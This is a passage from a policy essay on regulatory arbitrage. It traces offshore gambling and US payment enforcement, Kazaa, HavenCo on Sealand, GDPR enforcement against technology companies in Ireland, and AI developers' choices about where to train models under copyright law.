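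The experiment included no pledges or sanctions, so it does not overturn the 2021 result. It suggests that a breach could spread if rivals see it and nobody responds, which is a reason to punish quickly. It also gives some support to making pledges before a race starts, if they can change the first move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models into the same game, extended it to more than two companies, and found that the models behaved more extremely than people. Simulations with them may therefore be a poor guide to how company executives would respond to a pledge.

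## Offshore gambling and data havens

A sanction works only if it can reach the company that broke its promise. Some internet companies have moved abroad to avoid sanctions, and *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Froomkin, 1996) set out what were then good reasons to think this would work.

### Froomkin's argument

Froomkin argued that people with an internet connection can often choose which country's rules apply to them by dealing with someone in a country whose rules they prefer. Governments would struggle to prevent this because the internet breaks messages into packets that travel by whatever route is open, encryption hides what the messages contain, and services called remailers hide who sent them. A government could still cut its citizens off or ration their access, but the country would then lose much of the internet's economic value.

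In 1993, for example, a Canadian judge banned publication of the details of a murder trial. Within days Canadians had set up an online discussion group that carried foreign press reports of the case. Some universities deleted the group from their own computers, but their users could still read it on computers abroad. The government prosecuted people who handed out photocopies of foreign articles, but apparently did not prosecute anyone who spread the same material electronically.

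Froomkin concluded that controlling digital gambling would become "next to impossible". A government would not usually learn that a citizen had bet with a foreign bookmaker unless it intercepted the message, traced the payment or got help from the bookmaker's country, which had little reason to help if the bet was legal there. He also thought that a single data haven, a country willing to store information that other countries restrict, could undermine European privacy law.

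Froomkin did not think regulation in general was finished. Food, drugs and other physical goods would be as easy to regulate as before. Most taxes were safe too, because employers report wages and governments can require banks to help enforce the rules. Some customers would also prefer a strict regulator, since they might want their money back if a deal went wrong. He thought it impossible to say whether competition between countries would raise or lower standards. In a later blog post, *Regulatory Arbitrage Lives*, he worried that governments were getting better at blocking and filtering.

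### Antigua's licences and the prosecution of Jay Cohen

Online gambling companies soon tested Froomkin's argument. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, issued its first online gambling licences in 1996. Its sugar industry had declined, and a hurricane had just wrecked several of its hotels. According to *Offshore Internet Gambling and the World Trade Organization* (Pontell, Geis and Brown, 2007), it offered gambling companies an undersea cable to the United States and a free trade zone where they paid no import duties or local taxes. A casino licence cost $100,000 a year and a sports-betting licence $75,000. By 1999 Antigua had 119 licensed operators, which employed about 3,000 people and accounted for a tenth of the country's gross national product.

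Many of the offshore sites' customers were American. The US Justice Department maintained that all online gambling broke the Wire Act, a 1961 law against taking bets across borders by telephone or similar means. American courts disagreed about whether the law covered casino games. According to *Risky Business* (Laffey, 2008), the threat of prosecution kept large American casino companies out and left the market to offshore start-ups.

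One of these was World Sports Exchange, which Jay Cohen, a former financial trader, helped found in Antigua. The founders had taken legal advice and believed they were outside American law as long as their operations and assets were offshore. FBI agents placed bets with the company from the United States, and prosecutors charged Cohen in 1998. He went home voluntarily to clear his name, but a jury convicted him and he received a 21-month sentence. An American appeals court upheld the conviction in 2001. Grunfeld's *Don't Bet on the United States's Internet Gambling Laws* cites a reading of the case in which a foreign site breaks the Wire Act if the bet is illegal where the bettor is, regardless of the law where the site is.

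World Sports Exchange was still operating without Cohen nearly a decade after the charges. Laffey concludes that Cohen's main mistake was returning to the United States. The government could imprison a founder who entered the country but could not close a private company that stayed abroad.

The case may still have frightened other operators. By 2003 Antigua had only 29 gambling sites, with fewer than 500 employees, a decline that Pontell and colleagues link to Cohen's conviction. But total online gambling revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 1998 to $13 billion in 2005, half of it from the United States. So some of Antigua's operators had probably moved to other havens, such as Costa Rica, which let gambling companies operate without a licence.

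### Antigua at the World Trade Organization

Encouraged by Cohen, Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2003 that the United States had promised to open its market for recreational services but was shutting out Antiguan gambling companies. The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling, and that trade rules let a country restrict services to protect public morals.

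The WTO's Appellate Body accepted the moral argument in 2005 but found that the United States applied its ban unfairly, because American companies could take online bets on horse races. Two years later, a WTO panel found that the United States had still not complied.

Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year in compensation, but the arbitrator set the amount at $21 million. Binkley (2008), in *Remote Gaming Legislation in the United States*, explains that the arbitrator counted only Antigua's losses in horse-race betting, where the United States had treated it unfairly. Antigua could recover the $21 million each year by suspending its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the American trade office's record of the dispute, still lists it as "Pending".

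Antigua won the main legal argument, but the ruling did not get its companies back into the American market. Other small countries that host companies with mostly foreign customers are in the same position. They can promise not to enforce other countries' laws, but they have little power over whether those countries let the companies in.

### Acting on the payments

The Justice Department couldn't close a company in Antigua or Gibraltar, but most of the company's American customers paid it through American cards and bank accounts. Tracing payments was one of the three methods of detection that Froomkin had listed. The government could easily reach the banks and card networks that handled these payments, because they had offices, licences and much other business in the United States.

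At first the department relied on informal pressure. From 2003 it urged card issuers to refuse gambling payments, and Citibank and American Express did so. Gamblers switched to e-wallets, online accounts they could fill from a bank and use to pay gambling sites. The department also wrote to media companies about gambling advertisements. Google and Yahoo stopped taking them, and the gambling companies responded by advertising free "educational" versions of their sites under the same brand names.

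The companies felt safe enough to sell shares to the public. Between 2001 and 2006, fourteen companies that ran or served online gambling for Americans listed on the London Stock Exchange. The largest, PartyGaming, ran the poker site PartyPoker from Gibraltar and listed in 2005 at nearly £5 billion, more than the value of British Airways. Sportingbet warned in its prospectus that its business probably broke American law and that individuals could go to prison. In July 2006 the chief executive of BetOnSports told shareholders that the chance of a new American law passing was "remote". American authorities arrested him that month while he was changing planes in the United States.

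Less than three months later, on 30 September 2006, Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act as a last-minute addition to a port security bill, and President George W. Bush signed it on 13 October. The act made it unlawful to take payments for online bets that other laws already prohibited, and it made banks and card networks responsible for stopping those payments. As Grunfeld points out, it did not change which kinds of gambling were legal. It also did not penalize people who only placed bets.

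The payments law changed the value of being offshore. In the relocation condition, L is the business that a company loses by moving. For the gambling companies, L had been close to zero, because they could leave the United States, or never enter it, and still sell to Americans. The law was meant to raise L to the value of their whole American market.

Prosecutors then targeted the e-wallets that had replaced the cards. They charged the two founders of NETeller, which had earned 85% of its 2006 revenue from the United States, with conspiring to promote illegal gambling. The company later paid $136 million for immunity from prosecution. Binkley writes that the charges surprised many people because NETeller only processed payments.

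### Who left and who stayed

When the London Stock Exchange next opened, on Monday 2 October, PartyGaming's shares fell 60% in early trading, from about 107 pence to 43 (Elena, 2006, *Online Gambling Companies Tumble*), and ended the day down 58%. Grunfeld estimates that the listed gambling sites together lost $8 billion within a few days.

PartyGaming stopped taking bets from Americans on the day Bush signed the act, and the other London-listed companies withdrew too. One of them, 888 Holdings, gave up 55% of its business, according to its *Final Results*. The table shows how PartyGaming's revenue changed, using figures from its *Final Results* (2007) and Card Player's *PartyGaming Annual Results Show Strong Growth*.

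| Year | Revenue from US customers | Revenue from other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $825 million | $153 million | $978 million |
| 2006 (US until 13 October) | $780 million | $325 million | $1,105 million |
| 2007 | None | $458 million | $458 million |

PartyGaming also spent $243 million on reorganising after its withdrawal. Card Player's *Euro Poker News* reported that the company lost $47.1 million in the first half of 2007, after a profit of $320.5 million in the same period of 2006. Its market value fell from £4.6 billion in June 2006 to less than £1.3 billion a year later. But revenue from the rest of the world tripled in two years, so the company survived, and in 2009 it reached a non-prosecution agreement with the American authorities.

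Gibraltar had not withdrawn PartyGaming's licence or asked it to leave the American market. PartyGaming said it left out of respect for a "clear policy choice" by Congress. But Laffey attributes the exit to the company's stock market listing, because once Congress had acted, a company could no longer serve Americans and remain on the London Stock Exchange. Listing had brought these companies capital and the trust of customers and business partners, but it also made them obey a law they might otherwise have ignored.

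Private companies did not have this problem. PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and UltimateBet continued to accept Americans, and new payment companies appeared as the old ones withdrew. At first many gamblers stopped. The measurement firm ComScore found that American traffic to gambling sites fell 27% in the first month. Nielsen/NetRatings found a 56% fall at the ten largest sites, and PartyPoker went from 7.5 million users in September to 2.5 million in October, according to *Online Poker Playing Halved in October* (2006). The larger fall at the big sites suggests some players had already moved to smaller ones. By June 2007 American traffic to all three private sites had grown considerably. Card Player reported that in early 2008 PartyGaming acknowledged PartyPoker was losing market share to sites that still took American bets.

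### The prosecutions of April 2011

The private sites kept their American customers for another four and a half years. On 15 April 2011, federal prosecutors in New York charged eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, the three largest online poker companies in the American market. The charges included bank fraud, money laundering and illegal gambling. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also announced, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), that the government had seized the companies' web addresses.

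Besides people who ran poker sites, the defendants included payment processors and a bank official, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2011). The payments trade magazine The Green Sheet reported that the government sought $3 billion from the companies and froze 76 bank accounts in 14 countries. The bank fraud charge probably resulted indirectly from the 2006 law. If banks refuse to handle gambling payments, a gambling site has to hide what its payments are for, and deceiving a bank is a crime even where the legal status of poker is uncertain.

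The prosecutions largely achieved what the payments law had not. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker agreed to stop taking deposits from Americans and to accept an independent monitor, but the U.S. Department of Justice expressly allowed them to keep serving players in other countries. Absolute Poker made a similar agreement about returning American players' money, but did not get its web addresses back.

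Full Tilt's customers fared worst. In July 2012 the FBI arrested the company's chief executive, Raymond Bitar, at a New York airport. Prosecutors had already accused him of running a Ponzi scheme worth millions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Did the payments law work?

Within days, some people thought the law had proved Froomkin wrong. *Congress Sneaks Through Online Gambling Restrictions* (2006), a blog post by an opponent of the ban, called it a wake-up call for anyone who doubted "that the Internet is indeed regulable". The post predicted that some gamblers would get around the law but many would not, at least in the near term. Investors agreed, and the fourteen listed companies fell in value from £9.5 billion in June 2006 to about £3 billion a year later, by which time several had closed. Playtech, which depended less on the United States than most of the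 others, rose in value.

Laffey came to the opposite conclusion in 2008, arguing that prohibition does not work and would only return the industry to the secretive companies of the 1990s. In *Unintended Consequences Linger 15 Years After UIGEA Enactment*, Batt (2021) reports that offshore gambling continued "largely without interruption" until April 2011 and that illegal sites were still thriving a decade later. He quotes gambling lawyer Behnam Dayanim as saying the law had not substantially reduced illegal online gambling. The law also exempted fantasy sports, which gave DraftKings and FanDuel a customer base that they later used to dominate legal sports betting.

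The two sides are partly measuring different things. The law clearly drove out the listed companies, which had been the largest and most transparent in the business. It is harder to say whether the law reduced gambling, because the traffic figures count visits rather than money and cover only the first few months. Visits seem to have fallen sharply and then at least partly recovered.

Laffey's verdict also came before the 2011 prosecutions, which showed that the government could eventually force large private sites out of the American market too. But this took years, and in the meantime the law made some gamblers worse off. An American who played at PartyPoker in 2006 was dealing with a company that published accounts and answered to shareholders. A player who then moved to Full Tilt had much less protection for the money in their account.

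Companies seem to have obeyed more quickly when they depended more on institutions that had to respect American law, such as stock exchanges and banks. PartyGaming depended on many of them and left the American market within two weeks. PokerStars depended mainly on payment processors and held out until prosecutors went after those as well. World Sports Exchange, which was small and private, kept operating after its founder was prosecuted. An AI developer's dependence on suppliers of chips and cloud services could have the same effect.

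Froomkin's essay as a whole holds up better than its prediction about gambling. He saw that a government could enlist banks to enforce its rules, but he discussed this in connection with tax. He also expected electronic cash to remove most of the practical obstacles to cross-border trade, but the e-wallets that gamblers used belonged to companies, and prosecutors could charge the founders.

### Kazaa

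Sharman Networks, which bought the music-sharing program Kazaa, was legally based in Vanuatu, but its managers worked in Sydney and its users were all over the world. Courts exercised jurisdiction over it based on where its users and managers were.

In January 2003 a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled that record and film companies could sue Sharman there because it did business with many Californians. The record companies also sued in Australia, where they got court orders to search Sharman's Sydney premises for evidence. In *Universal Music Australia v Sharman License Holdings* (2005), the Federal Court of Australia held that Sharman and its chief executive had authorised their users' copyright infringement. The following year Sharman settled with the major record companies for more than $100 million.

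Vanuatu's lack of a copyright law did not protect Sharman, because neither court needed Vanuatu's cooperation to hear the case. Sharman had moved its legal seat, the easiest part of the business to move, but left its managers in a country with strict copyright law and courts willing to enforce it. The lawsuits still took years, and people kept sharing music through Kazaa in the meantime.

### HavenCo

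HavenCo's founders took the idea of a haven further by moving their computers to Sealand, which claimed to be its own country. Grimmelmann (2012) tells the company's history in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*. Sealand is a platform seven miles off the English coast that Britain built for anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges because the platform was then outside British waters, and he took the ruling as support for his claim to independence.

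HavenCo opened on Sealand in 2000 to host websites and data that were illegal elsewhere, though it refused spam, money laundering and child pornography. One of its founders, Sean Hastings, had run a hosting company in Anguilla, but Anguilla prohibited gambling and pornography, and its courts could shut a company down. Sealand had no courts or regulators. The founders predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year.

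HavenCo attracted about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. The company that provided its fibre-optic connection went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which cut HavenCo off for two months. The replacement satellite link was about as fast as one good home connection. HavenCo's server rooms were never full of servers, nor were they filled with nitrogen to keep intruders out, as press reports had claimed. Demand for a place beyond the law was apparently much lower than HavenCo's founders had expected, at least for one with such a poor connection.

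Sealand's rulers, the Bates family, also cared what other countries thought. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur wanted to use HavenCo to stream films from legally bought DVDs to one customer at a time. The family refused because they feared that the United States would put pressure on Britain, and Britain on them. They wanted other countries to recognise Sealand, and a reputation for piracy would not help. Ryan Lackey, who ran HavenCo, later complained that it faced more restrictions than an American internet provider.

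In November 2002, Lackey agreed to let Sealand take over HavenCo and restructure its debts. He says the Bates family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept computers he owned. Roy Bates's son Michael disputes this and says he had also put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo for almost no return. The new management prohibited copyright infringement, and the company's website went offline in 2008.

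The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu had earlier emphasised the power of governments over the banks and other intermediaries that HavenCo needed. Grimmelmann considers this true but incomplete, and the history supports him, because no government ever had to shut HavenCo down. He argues that it failed "not from too much law, but too little". A company depends on law to enforce its contracts and protect its property, and HavenCo had deliberately gone where no independent court could do either. The company had called a breach of contract by the royal family unlikely in its business plan, because once it occupied the platform, "we will control Sealand".

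## Technology companies in Ireland under European privacy law

HavenCo and the gambling companies looked for countries with weaker rules. In the European Union, a company can influence who enforces the rules by choosing where to put its main European office. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, applies in every member state, but a company deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has that office. For Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X, that authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

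A company loses little through this kind of arbitrage. If it moves its European seat from Paris to Dublin, it keeps all its European customers, so L in the relocation condition is close to zero. Its duties stay the same, but its expected penalty falls if the Irish authority is slower or more lenient than the French one.

### The one-stop-shop

The EU calls this arrangement the one-stop-shop. It saves a company that operates across Europe from answering to a separate authority in each country. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that a company's main establishment is usually the place of its central administration, or the place where it makes its key decisions about data. The authority there leads the company's cross-border cases, which go through four steps:

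1. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
2. It sends the draft to the other national authorities concerned, which can object.
3. It either amends the draft to meet the objections or refers them to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit.
4. The board issues a binding decision, and the lead authority has to follow it in its final decision.

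Other authorities can also force the lead authority to investigate further. In December 2022 the board told Ireland to look into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handled especially sensitive data, such as health information. The Irish authority sued, arguing that the board had exceeded its powers, and lost in January 2025.

### Tax, language and regulation

Facebook set up its Irish subsidiary in 2008, ten years before the one-stop-shop began, so that is very unlikely to be why it chose Ireland. *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach*, a Reuters article in The Irish Times from April 2018, reports that Facebook, like many other American technology companies, used its Irish subsidiary to benefit from low Irish tax rates on revenue from advertisers outside North America.

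Language probably helped too, but the evidence for it is weaker. English may have narrowed the choice to a few countries, but it can't explain why companies preferred Ireland to Britain. In 2008 Britain was also an English-speaking EU member, with a much larger workforce, and it taxed company profits at 28%, compared with 12.5% in Ireland.

Regulation could still explain why companies stayed in Ireland, or why later ones came. When TikTok's Irish company took responsibility for European users' data in 2020, TikTok could already examine the Irish authority's record. But Ireland's tax rate was also still low, so TikTok's choice doesn't show whether regulation or tax mattered more.

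### Facebook moves 1.5 billion contracts

In spring 2018, Facebook made the clearest move to escape the GDPR by changing its terms so that its American company, instead of its Irish one, was responsible for 1.5 billion users outside Europe. Until then, everyone who used Facebook outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the Irish company. The GDPR covers companies established in the EU even when their users live elsewhere, so it would have protected almost 1.9 billion Facebook users. After the change, only the 370 million in Europe still had a contract with the Irish company.

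Facebook said it made the change because EU law requires privacy notices to use legal terms that don't exist in American law. It also said it would apply the same privacy protections everywhere. But Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, pointed out that the 1.5 billion users could no longer complain to the Irish authority or go to Irish courts. In effect, Facebook had replaced a legal duty to these users with a voluntary commitment.

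LinkedIn made a similar change the same spring. After Brexit, Google and then Facebook also moved their British users' contracts to the United States, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Facebook’s UK users shift from remit of Dublin HQ* (2020), although British privacy law still mirrored the GDPR at the time.

Facebook said the 2018 transfer had no tax implications, and it was recruiting more than 100 people in Ireland that year. It could therefore keep the Irish office and its tax benefits while removing most of its users from Irish privacy enforcement. The transfer is also some evidence that Facebook thought the Irish authority might penalize it, since a company that expected no penalties would have gained little from the move. But Facebook may also have wanted to avoid private lawsuits and paperwork.

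### Caseload and delays

By the end of 2025, the Irish authority had taken the lead on 1,927 cross-border complaints, 88% of those it had received under the GDPR. It had concluded 79% of them. Authorities in other countries had forwarded two-thirds of the complaints. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208, so the backlog grew. It also had 53 cross-border inquiries open. Its 2025 budget was €29 million, about an eighteenth of the fine it imposed on TikTok.

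Some cases take years. In November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine for the owner of the dating app Tinder, after an inquiry opened in January 2020. In another case, a user asked Meta for a copy of their data in 2018, and the commission did not issue a preliminary draft decision on Meta's refusal until October 2025. Meta then went to court to challenge the draft.

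The authority is slow with public bodies as well as technology companies, although public bodies have no comparable lobbying power. In October 2019 it opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on an Irish hospital laboratory, and it sent the health service a draft decision in December 2025. This suggests that limited capacity and long procedures explain a good part of the delays that critics see as favouring technology companies.

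### How WhatsApp's fine rose to €225 million

The WhatsApp case shows how the other authorities can respond to a lenient draft decision. The dates come mainly from the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2018 | Ireland opens an inquiry into whether WhatsApp tells people clearly what it does with their data |
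| December 2020 | Ireland sends the other authorities a draft decision, and eight of them object |
| 3 June 2021 | Ireland refers the dispute to the board |
| 28 July 2021 | The board orders Ireland to amend its findings and raise the fine |
| 2 September 2021 | Ireland announces a fine of €225 million |
| 7 December 2022 | The EU's General Court dismisses WhatsApp's challenge to the board's decision without examining its merits |
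| 10 February 2026 | The Court of Justice overturns that ruling and tells the General Court to examine the merits |

The Irish draft had proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog (2021). The board added a breach of the GDPR's general principle of transparency, which accounted for €90 million of the final fine, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Without that breach, the fine would still have been €135 million, 2.7 times the top of the Irish range. The other authorities therefore disagreed with Ireland about the size of the fine as well as about what WhatsApp had done wrong.

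By the end of 2023 the board had settled nine disputes over draft decisions. Eight concerned Irish drafts, and the board ordered at least some change to each. The most expensive change concerned Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland had proposed ordering Meta to stop the transfers without fining it. The board required a fine, which Ireland set at €1.2 billion in May 2023.

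Open disagreement seems to have become rarer since. Seven of the authority's final decisions in 2025 went through the cooperation procedure. Its annual report mentions a formal objection to only one of them, about Microsoft, and the authority resolved that objection by revising its draft. The other authorities accepted its decision to fine TikTok €530 million. Perhaps the Irish authority now writes drafts that it expects the board to accept.

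Choosing Ireland no longer lets a company count on a low fine. But it still affects when the fine comes, because the other authorities normally have to wait for an Irish draft decision before they can object.

### Fines that companies have not paid

The Irish authority had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5% of the total, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). In 2025 the authority collected €125,000, all of it from a Dublin education board that did not contest its fine. Irish law requires a court to confirm every fine before it becomes payable, and large companies appeal before that happens. Confirmation took six months even for the education board.

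| Company | Fine | Reason | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | €225 million, 2021 | Unclear privacy information | Back before the EU's General Court |
| Meta | €1.2 billion, 2023 | Data transfers to the United States | Meta has appealed |
| LinkedIn | €310 million, 2024 | Analysing users' behaviour for targeted advertising | Irish Supreme Court to hear preliminary issues |
| TikTok | €530 million, 2025 | Access to European data from China | High Court upheld the fine in June 2026 |
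| Google | €403 million, 2026 | Use of location data | Google challenged it in November 2026 |
| Tinder's owner | €11 million, 2026 | Handling of users' data requests | The company challenged it in November 2026 |

The share paid so far is a poor estimate of p, the probability that a company will have to pay, because courts have not yet ruled on the fines that make up most of the total. But delay makes a fine cheaper. If a company earns 8% a year on the money it has not yet paid, and the fine carries no interest, paying €530 million five years late costs as much as paying about €361 million on time.

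Appeals may also become harder for the authority to win. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026) reports the latest step in LinkedIn's case. One issue in the case is whether a court may consider evidence the company never showed the authority. If it can, companies could save some of their best arguments for court.

The February 2026 WhatsApp ruling also lets companies challenge the board's binding decisions, including its corrections to Irish drafts, directly in the EU courts. According to UNN's *EU's top court allows WhatsApp to appeal multi-million privacy fines*, which relays a Politico report, this should unblock other appeals, including Meta's. The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) reports that WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the board an "unelected authority".

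The order that came with TikTok's fine may matter more to the company than the fine itself. In April 2025 the Irish authority gave TikTok six months to make its handling of European data comply with the GDPR or suspend transfers to China, where staff of its parent company, ByteDance, could view the data remotely. TikTok told the High Court that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. It had an obvious interest in a high estimate, but the court put the order on hold in November 2025, on condition that TikTok tell its users more about the transfers.

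In June 2026 the High Court ruled that TikTok had broken the law but told the authority to reconsider the suspension. TikTok can keep sending data to China in the meantime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). The authority also has a second inquiry open. During the first, TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that some of it had been on servers there.

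### Training AI on European users' data

The Irish authority has acted much faster on AI training, mostly without fines. In June 2024 it asked Meta to postpone training its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta agreed. Before going ahead in 2025, Meta notified users, gave them more time to object and an easier form for doing so, and improved its measures for removing identifying details. It also has to report on how well these safeguards work after a training run with European data.

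X had already started using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. The authority took the company to the High Court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August that year. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into whether such training is lawful, and it was still gathering information at the end of the year.

LinkedIn told the authority about its own training plans eight months in advance. After the authority raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the amount of data it would use, strengthened protections for users under 18 and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content. OpenAI also showed the authority the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out online tasks for users, before launching it in the EU in July 2025.

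The postponed launch probably gave the authority more influence over Meta than another fine would have, because a delay costs a company money immediately, while a fine may cost it nothing for years. But people who don't want Meta or LinkedIn to train on their data still have to object, and the authority says it has not approved either company's training or found it compliant. If it later finds the training unlawful, it may struggle to undo the breach, because one person's data is hard to remove from a trained model.

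### The authority's defence and the 2025 reform

Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies "have successfully captured the Irish privacy regulator" to prevent enforcement of the GDPR. The regulator argues that early contact with companies prevents harm and that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist". In 2025 it recorded 352 supervisory contacts directly related to multinational technology companies, 200 of which it started. The changes to Meta's and LinkedIn's training plans came out of these contacts, though a critic could call some of the contacts lobbying.

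The authority can also cite its fines. Ireland imposed nearly €531 million of Europe's €1.1 billion in privacy fines in 2025, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. But almost all of Ireland's total came from the TikTok case, while France imposed 84 fines totalling €486 million.

Regulatory capture fits the Irish authority's earlier record better than its recent one. Until 2023, other European authorities repeatedly had to push it to impose higher fines. Since then, it has imposed large fines with their agreement and defended them in court. Most of the money remains unpaid because of appeals and the need for court confirmation, neither of which the authority controls.

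In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases, which will apply from April 2027. It normally gives the lead authority 15 months to investigate and submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. These deadlines would have made a large difference in the Tinder case, where the Irish authority took more than six years to reach a decision. They would have changed little in the WhatsApp case, because the authority produced its draft in two years and the company has now spent more than five years contesting the result in court. For general-purpose AI models, the AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of enforcement, so developers cannot choose a national enforcer.

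## Whether AI developers relocate

An AI developer can choose where to train a model and where to sell it, and it can threaten to move the whole company. Developers have often trained models outside the countries where people use them, and they have held products back from Europe. No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters to another country to escape AI rules.

### Training where the law permits copying

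Moving a training run costs a developer less than any other kind of relocation. The developer keeps its customers and staff, so L in the relocation condition is close to zero, and M is only the extra cost of using chips abroad. Copyright law gives developers the clearest motive to move training, because it generally applies where the copying happens and some countries permit much more copying than others.

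Japan's copyright law is among the most permissive for training AI models. Since 2019, article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone copy a work for data analysis, including for profit, as long as the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. Training a model usually qualifies. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Training a model specifically to reproduce one artist's work may also fall outside the exception.

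Singapore's copyright exception, in force since 2021, covers "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. Companies can use it for commercial purposes, and a website's terms cannot override it. But the developer needs lawful access to the work, so it cannot bypass a paywall. It can also share its copies only for limited purposes, such as checking results.

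Britain's copyright exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research. The EU also allows commercial copying for this purpose, unless the copyright owner has refused. If the owners of European pages have refused, a developer could try copying the pages on servers in Japan or Singapore instead.

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving a training run to either country for this reason. Most frontier developers are American and can already argue at home that training is fair use, although American courts have not settled how far that defence goes. Developers also need very many chips in one place, which probably matters more to them than the details of Japanese copyright law.

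### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British case shows how much the location of training can matter. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability was registered in Britain and employed developers there. According to Bird & Bird, which defended Stability, Getty asked the court to infer from such facts that Stability had downloaded the images in Britain. Stability tried and failed to have this claim thrown out before trial.

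By the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, according to Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*, and it dropped its training claim shortly before closing submissions. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) describes the use of computers abroad as the single fact that defeated Getty's main claims. The court never decided whether training on copyrighted works without a licence is itself an infringement.

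Getty still had a claim about the finished model. British law prohibits people from importing or dealing in an article they have reason to believe is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls this a novel attempt to overcome the territorial limits of copyright. If it had succeeded, anyone who downloaded a model in Britain might have infringed copyright, no matter where the developer had trained it.

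The High Court rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. The judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion was not a copy because it did not store the photographs. But a week later, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. If other courts agree with the Munich court, training abroad will give developers less protection, because the model will still contain the copies when it is used elsewhere.

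Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. The judge said this point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal cannot revive the training claim. A victory for Getty would mainly affect models that people download in Britain, because using a model on a foreign server does not import it.

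Stability may not have considered British law when it chose its computers. It rented them from Amazon's cloud service, an ordinary choice for a start-up that needed chips. So the case shows developers that relocating training to avoid copyright could work, but it isn't evidence that they do it.

Training abroad also gives a developer only partial protection. Getty is suing Stability in the United States too, and plans to use the British court's factual findings there, according to Travers Smith. A developer that trains abroad therefore exchanges one country's copyright law for another's, and gains from the exchange only if the other law is more lenient. It may also gain from secrecy. Getty complained that even well-resourced companies struggle to protect their work when developers do not have to disclose how they trained their models.

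### The EU's answer in recital 106

The EU has tried to remove the advantage of training abroad by imposing copyright duties on providers that sell their models in the EU. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the act's explanatory introduction, extends this to any provider on the EU market "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU through lower copyright standards elsewhere.

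If the recital is effective, a developer that trains a model in Tokyo and sells it in Paris must still respect a French newspaper's refusal. Moving the training run would not reduce the developer's compliance costs, as with other rules that depend on where users are.

Lawyers disagree about whether the recital has legal effect. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that recitals are not binding and cannot override the articles they introduce. Article 53 refers only to compliance with "Union law on copyright", which does not normally cover copying in Japan. A developer could therefore argue that its policy complies with EU copyright law without covering foreign training.

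Supporters of the recital reply that the duty to have a copyright policy is a condition of selling in the EU, like a safety standard for imported toys, so it does not extend EU copyright law to Japan. Courts also use recitals to interpret unclear articles, and a policy that ignored foreign training would be nearly useless when so much training happens outside the EU. This reading seems to fit the act's purpose better, but the wording of article 53 gives developers a serious argument against it. Even if courts follow the recital, the regulator could penalise the developer, but a newspaper would not clearly have the right to sue for copying that took place in Japan.

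### Threats to leave Europe and California

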